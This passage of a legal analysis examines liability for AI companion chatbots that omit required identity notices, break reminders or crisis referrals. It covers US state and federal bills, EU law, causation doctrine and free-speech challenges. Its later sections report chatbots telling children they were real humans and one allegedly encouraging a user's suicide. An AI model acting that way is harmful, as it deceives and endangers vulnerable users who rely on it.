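Under section 101(c)(5), a product that does not comply with an applicable "product safety statute" is "deemed defective" for inadequate warnings about the risks that the statute seeks to reduce. A court may consider compliance but can still find a defect. Omitting a notice that a disclosure statute requires would therefore hurt the company more than providing it would help.

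Even if (c)(5) deems a product defective, the claimant must still prove under section 101(a)(2) that the developer failed to use reasonable care over its warnings and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. A court might treat the defect as proof of carelessness, because otherwise (c)(5) would accomplish little, but the text does not require it to. The bill has a separate strict-liability claim that does not require carelessness, but (c)(5) applies only to claims under (a)(2).

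The bill also does not define "product safety statute". SB 243's crisis protocol could plausibly qualify because it concerns a physical danger from using the product. A rule requiring a chatbot to identify itself looks more like consumer protection. Even if a court treated all of SB 243 as a safety statute, a missing identity notice would make the product defective only for the risks the notice is meant to reduce, which raises the same dispute as section 669.

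Another difficulty is that SB 243 regulates operators, while the bill mainly targets developers. OpenAI is both the operator and the developer of ChatGPT. But suppose a small company runs a companion app built by another firm and omits the crisis referral. The small company is the operator under SB 243 but probably only a deployer under the bill. A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the claimant would have to argue that the developer's product was defective because a different company broke the law.

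Section 304 would override state laws only where they conflict with the act, and would let states keep stronger protections. SB 243, Adam's Law and most common-law claims would survive. Section 501 would apply the act to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Families whose children died before 2026 could use the act if they sued within four years of discovering the harm and its cause, though those who have settled would probably still be bound by their settlements.

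The bill is still a proposal. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Critics can object that the bill covers far too much because its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that makes recommendations. A supporter could answer that the claimant must still prove carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect. Companies can also object that the bill promises predictability but adds a federal layer to fifty sets of state rules. That criticism is fair, though a single national rule would have to weaken some states' protections. Companies can further complain that Section 501 applies to past conduct, which they cannot change. State law could already make them liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, but that answer is weaker where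 courts had refused to treat software as a product.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), or SB 3502, uses a similar test for warnings but gives compliance more weight. State senator Rachel Ventura introduced it in February 2026. A court would presume that a product is not defective if the company had, among other things, tested it according to industry best practice and disclosed foreseeable risks directly to consumers. For products that people under 17 are likely to use, the company would also have to inform their guardians. The claimant could rebut this presumption, but the company would have to give something close to a real hazard warning to get it.

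The Illinois bill also has a serious drafting problem. It joins careless design, inadequate warnings and breach of warranty with "and", where the federal bill uses "or". Read literally, the Illinois bill would require a claimant to prove all three.

### The European Union

The AI Act lets national authorities fine a provider that breaches Article 50, but it gives the injured user no claim for damages. The user must seek damages under other law, such as Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological injury as well as physical injury. Its recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly marketed, so a major update could bring an older chatbot under the directive.

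Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. The company can rebut the presumption. Compliance is relevant to whether a product is defective, but it is a defense only if the law required the feature that made the product defective.

It is unsettled whether Article 50 is such a safety requirement. The AI Act aims to protect health and safety, and the European Commission expects, in its guidelines, extra reminders for companion chatbots that foster emotional attachment. But the recital that explains Article 50 refers to "impersonation or deception". If a court accepted the presumption at all, it would probably do so only for a user who was injured because they believed the chatbot was human. A claimant who always knew it was a machine would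 have to prove the defect another way, for example by pointing to poor instructions.

### What the seven-hour session is worth

In the earlier example, the operator knew that a user in California was 15 and should have sent the user five messages during one session in November 2026. Suppose the operator sent none and had no crisis protocol. Suppose also that the character replied once a minute and that no reasonable person would have mistaken it for a human. SB 243 does not explain how to count violations.

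| How the court counts | Violations | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| One for the injured user | 1 | $1,000 |
| One for each duty breached (disclosure, suitability notice, reminders, protocol) | 4 | $4,000 |
| One for each missing message | 5 | $5,000 |
| One for each of 420 replies sent without a protocol, plus the four other missing messages | 424 | $424,000 |

The last reading relies on the rule that an operator must keep a chatbot from "engaging with users" unless it has a protocol. ZwillGen also expects that damages could add up over repeated interactions. But a court would probably hesitate to make the award depend on how fast the chatbot writes. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about civil penalties for false sales pitches, the California Supreme Court counted victims rather than individual misstatements, which favors the $1,000 figure. However, SB 243 requires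 reminders at set intervals, so it would be natural to count each missed reminder. According to the California Legislature, an earlier draft of Adam's Law made each missed AI notice a "discrete violation", but neither the final version nor SB 243 does so.

The claimant must also connect the injury to a violation. If only the missing crisis referral caused harm, the court might award $1,000 and ignore the other omissions. The method of counting matters less when the injury is serious, because the claimant receives the greater of actual damages and the statutory minimum, not their sum. If the teenager needed $30,000 of therapy because of the violations, the first three readings would all produce $30,000. The minimum matters most in class actions over smaller injuries. At $5,000 each, 10,000 injured teenagers could claim $50 million.

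In New York, the same omissions could cost the operator $15,000 for the day, or perhaps $30,000 if the court counted the notice and the crisis protocol separately.

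## Judging whether a notice would have prevented the harm

A claimant who proves that an operator left out a notice must usually also prove that the notice would have changed what happened. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, the California Supreme Court restated the rule that a failure to warn must be a "substantial factor" in the injury (Groban, 2024). A missing notice counts if its contribution was more than negligible or theoretical, even if it was not the only cause. That matters in chatbot cases because many users were depressed or in trouble at home before they opened the app. But the claim ordinarily fails if the same injury would have happened with the notice.

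### The heeding presumption

Nobody can observe what a user would have done if the company had warned them. Some courts address this with the heeding presumption. They assume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise, for example with evidence that the user habitually ignored similar warnings.

Biernier (2012), in *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*, argues for the presumption from the claimant's side. The presumption gives companies a reason to warn, and it helps families of users who have died and cannot testify. Twerski, one of the scholars behind the "reasonable alternative warning" proposal, and a co-author have objected that the presumption can remove causation from the claim almost entirely.

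States treat the presumption differently. Missouri applies it. Pennsylvania and Texas allow it for some products but not for prescription drugs and devices, according to Bexis (2015), who writes for a blog aimed at defense lawyers.

California does not presume that a plaintiff would have heeded a warning. In *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Company* (2010), a gas explosion burned two plumbers who were trying to light a water heater. New steel pipes had stripped the gas of the odorant that should have alerted them. A jury found that the gas company should have warned about this and awarded each man more than $6 million. The California Court of Appeal reversed. It agreed that the plumbers would have acted differently had they known, but it found no evidence that any warning would have reached them. They had not read the heater's installation manual, which mentioned that the smell can fade.

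The court contrasted gas with cigarettes and table saws, whose makers can put a warning on the product. A chatbot is more like cigarettes, because the operator can put a warning on the user's screen. Warning a parent is harder. A mother who says she would have deleted the app must explain how the warning would have reached her, perhaps through an email at sign-up or an app-store page she read before approving the download. Garcia did not have to prove this at the pleading stage in Florida, but a parent in California would need evidence of it by trial.

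Biernier describes *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), which failed on causation in a federal court applying California law. A man died by suicide six days after starting the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow argued that Pfizer should have warned of the risk of suicide. The doctor testified that he would pass such information on to patients. But the widow's lawyer never asked him whether a warning in the package would have stopped him from prescribing the drug, and admitted to the judge that he had feared the answer. A lawyer in a chatbot case should ask a father whether a warning would have led him to take the phone away, not only whether he would have wanted to know.

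*Himes* has since made this proof easier for prescription products. A patient can now win by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The patient's testimony in hindsight is not decisive. If courts applied this test to chatbots, they would ask what a prudent user or parent would have done, and a grieving parent's testimony would carry less weight.

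New York law is unsettled on whether juries should presume that a person would have heeded a warning. The state's highest court left the question open in 2016, and federal judges applying New York law have disagreed. In *Castorina v A.C. & S.*, a state trial court refused to tell a jury to presume that a man who died of lung cancer would have heeded a warning about asbestos (Jaffe, 2017). He had smoked for 50 years and admitted that he never paid attention to the warnings on cigarette packs. Yeary (2017) reports that a federal judge applying New York law rejected the presumption in a drug case later the same year.

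The presumption may make little practical difference. Jaffe observed that even without it, the burden is "not onerous", because a bare statement from the claimant, a relative, a co-worker or a friend can be enough. Jaffe also cited authority for limiting the presumption to people who cannot testify, a group that would include the user in many chatbot suits.

A New York claimant may find causation easier to prove when a statute required the missing notice than when only the common law required a warning. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a buggy driver broke a statute by traveling after dark without lights, and the state's highest court held that a jury could infer that this caused the collision. Jaffe distinguished that case because nobody in *Castorina* had broken a statute, but an operator without a crisis protocol has broken Article 47. However, unlike lights, which make a buggy visible whatever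 anyone else does, a hotline number helps only a user who calls it.

### Does a "not human" notice change anything?

An operator that omitted an identity notice will probably argue that the user already knew the chatbot was not human. Research on companion users gives this argument some support. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes a February 2026 opinion paper on the question by public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not tease them or tell the whole school, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

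Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not a person could do harm. An isolated person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone after another reminder. They suggest that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. One youth expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. They expect less risk when the conversation is less emotional.

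The paper draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders, so it does not estimate how much a reminder changes trust, attachment or disclosure. One youth's message is not enough to establish that a reminder contributed to the death. Studies of people who are already attached cannot show whether an early notice would have kept others from becoming attached. The researchers call for studies of when operators should send or pause reminders.

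There is also evidence that users can forget they are talking to software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, which says that even trained engineers confuse chatbots with humans despite reminders in the product, especially when the chatbot insists that it is a person. The committee also quotes research suggesting that users are often fully aware "in reflective moments" that a companion is not real. Both findings can be true, because someone who knows that a character is software may lose sight of that fact hours into a conversation.

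A missing identity notice is therefore most likely to matter when the chatbot deceived the user into thinking it was human. If the user knew it was a chatbot, the claimant needs a more specific argument, such as that a reminder in the fifth hour would have interrupted the user's absorption in the conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern raises a different problem for operators in New York, because the three-hour rule has no exception for a user in distress. In the seven-hour session, the operator had to send the 6 p.m. reminder to a teenager who had written at 4:30 about dying, though it could word the reminder gently and put the hotline number beside it.

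### Do users take a break or call for help?

To judge a break reminder, one would want to know whether people stop using the chatbot after seeing it, and for how long. Neither the research on attachment nor the experiments on crisis messages described below measured this. Operators could use their own logs to compare what users do just after a reminder with what similar users do at the same point without one. California requires the reminder for known minors but not for adults, so an operator could compare users just below and just above 18. If some operators switch the reminder off when the rule lapses in January 2027, that will allow another comparison.

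Even a clear fall in session length would not show whether a notice prevents suicide. A dependent user may take a ten-minute break and come back for the same reasons as before. Suicide is also so rare that a study would need an enormous number of users to detect an effect on it.

Researchers have tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis, which is related to the crisis referral but not the same. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes an experiment in which researchers sent five companion apps more than 1,000 crisis messages, some explicit and some veiled, and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. The review also reports an analysis of 3,200 real mental-health conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 37% of which contained messages about suicide, homicide or another crisis.

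The experiment is good evidence that companion apps can fail when a referral is due. It doesn't measure compliance with SB 243 or Article 47, because a reply could be unhelpful and still include a hotline number, or be sympathetic without including one. Researchers wrote the messages, so the experiment cannot show whether a real user would have called a hotline, let alone whether the call would have prevented a death. The 37% figure applies to conversations about mental health on one service, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users are in crisis.

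Better figures on crisis referrals are due from July 1, 2027, when SB 243 starts requiring operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many they issued in the previous year. The office must post the data online. The reports cannot identify users, so they will show how often operators referred users to crisis services but not who followed up. A low count could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the software missed them.

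### Testing the notice in a particular case

Studies of groups cannot show what one user would have done, so a court will depend heavily on that user's records. The same six questions apply whether a company relies on a notice it gave or a claimant argues that one was missing. In the second case, the questions are about what would have happened if the operator had sent the notice.

| Question | Records that help answer it |
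|---|---|
| Did the app show the message? | Server logs, and screenshots of the version the user had |
| Did the user notice it? | Time on screen, taps and dismissals, and what the user typed next |
| Did the user understand it? | The exact wording, the user's age and language, and any tests with similar users |
| Did it come in time? | Timestamps for the message, the first sign of danger and the injury |
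| Did it address the risk that caused the injury? | Medical records, and the operator's own risk assessments |
| Did the chatbot contradict it? | The full transcript, including conversations with other characters |

If the warning was meant for a parent, the useful records are emails, app-store receipts and parental-control settings.

Suppose the operator failed to send the 3 p.m. reminder but had logged the teenager closing each of the last forty reminders within two seconds. The missing reminder probably made no difference, but the teenager might still have heeded a hazard warning. In *Castorina*, the boiler company pointed to the dead man's indifference to cigarette warnings, and the claimants answered that asbestos was different. The teenager could likewise argue that a warning that heavy use can deepen depression differs from a reminder, because it would have been new information to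 them.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently visible on the screen where users type. An operator that did so could easily prove that it had shown the warning, but not that a user still noticed it after a month.

A chatbot's own messages can also undo a notice that passes every other test. The attorneys general listed conversations that parents had reported publicly, including some in which a chatbot told a child that it was a real human and felt abandoned. A child who believed that would not believe a notice saying the chatbot was an AI. The Assembly committee describes the death of a 23-year-old in Texas, whose suicide ChatGPT allegedly encouraged over a four-hour conversation. In a conversation like that, a hotline number would appear among hundreds of words encouraging suicide. The number alone would be a weak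 defense, because the jury would also consider the rest of the transcript.

### Free-speech challenges to required notices

The same evidence matters when a company asks a court to strike down a notice requirement. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. But courts are more lenient about some commercial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that, under this standard, a state can generally require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that dispels possible confusion or deception. The requirement must be reasonably related to that purpose and not unduly burdensome. A notice that falls outside *Zauderer* may face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to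 show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

Colorado's social-media law failed that stricter test in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The law required platforms to inform users under 18 about social media's effects on the developing brain and on their health. Platforms could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and repeating it every half hour. Colorado argued that the notices were factual and uncontroversial and that the platforms' speech was commercial. The court concluded that the platforms were probably engaged in expressive speech and that Colorado was making them deliver the state's message. It accepted that protecting children's health was a compelling interest but found that the state probably had less restrictive options.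 According to CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025), the judge suggested that Colorado could reward voluntary notices or warn minors itself.

The ruling is preliminary, and Colorado appealed. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado. The states reply that the law calls for "fact-based notices" about products that many users find addictive, and that excessive use makes young people more susceptible to depression, self-harm and suicide, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026).

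NetChoice, the trade association that sued Colorado, has also challenged Minnesota's warning labels, according to *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* (Law360). It sued New York on November 13, 2026, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). California's AB 56 faces a similar suit, described in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026). These cases all concern social media warnings, not the chatbot notices in SB 243 or Article 47.

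An identity notice should be the easiest chatbot message to defend, because it prevents deception and nobody seriously disputes that a chatbot is not human. A crisis referral is also factual, but an operator could cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that made clinics advertise state-provided services, including abortion. The comparison is weak because suicide hotlines are not controversial in that way. California's suitability notice is more open to challenge because it expresses a judgment about the product, though a cautious one. A required statement that chatbots deepen depression would most resemble Colorado's notice.

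States may argue that chatbots deserve less protection than social media because no human chooses a chatbot's words. The Assembly committee takes this view, relying partly on Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that AI may weaken the link between a platform's output and human expression. The argument supports limits on what a chatbot may say better than it supports a compelled notice, because a notice requirement makes the company speak, and the company's own rights do not depend on whether the chatbot has any. The Senate Judiciary Committee defended Adam's Law differently, describing its AI notices and alerts to parents as minimal impositions that protect children. This was the committee's view of a pending bill, and a court need not share it.

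Research on whether notices work could therefore affect both kinds of case. Strong evidence that heavy use deepens depression would help a state defend a hazard warning as factual and help a claimant prove that the company should have warned users even if no statute required it. Evidence that "not human" reminders have no effect, or make isolated users worse, would help a company argue that a missed reminder caused no injury. It would also give the company a reason to ask a court to strike down the reminder requirement.
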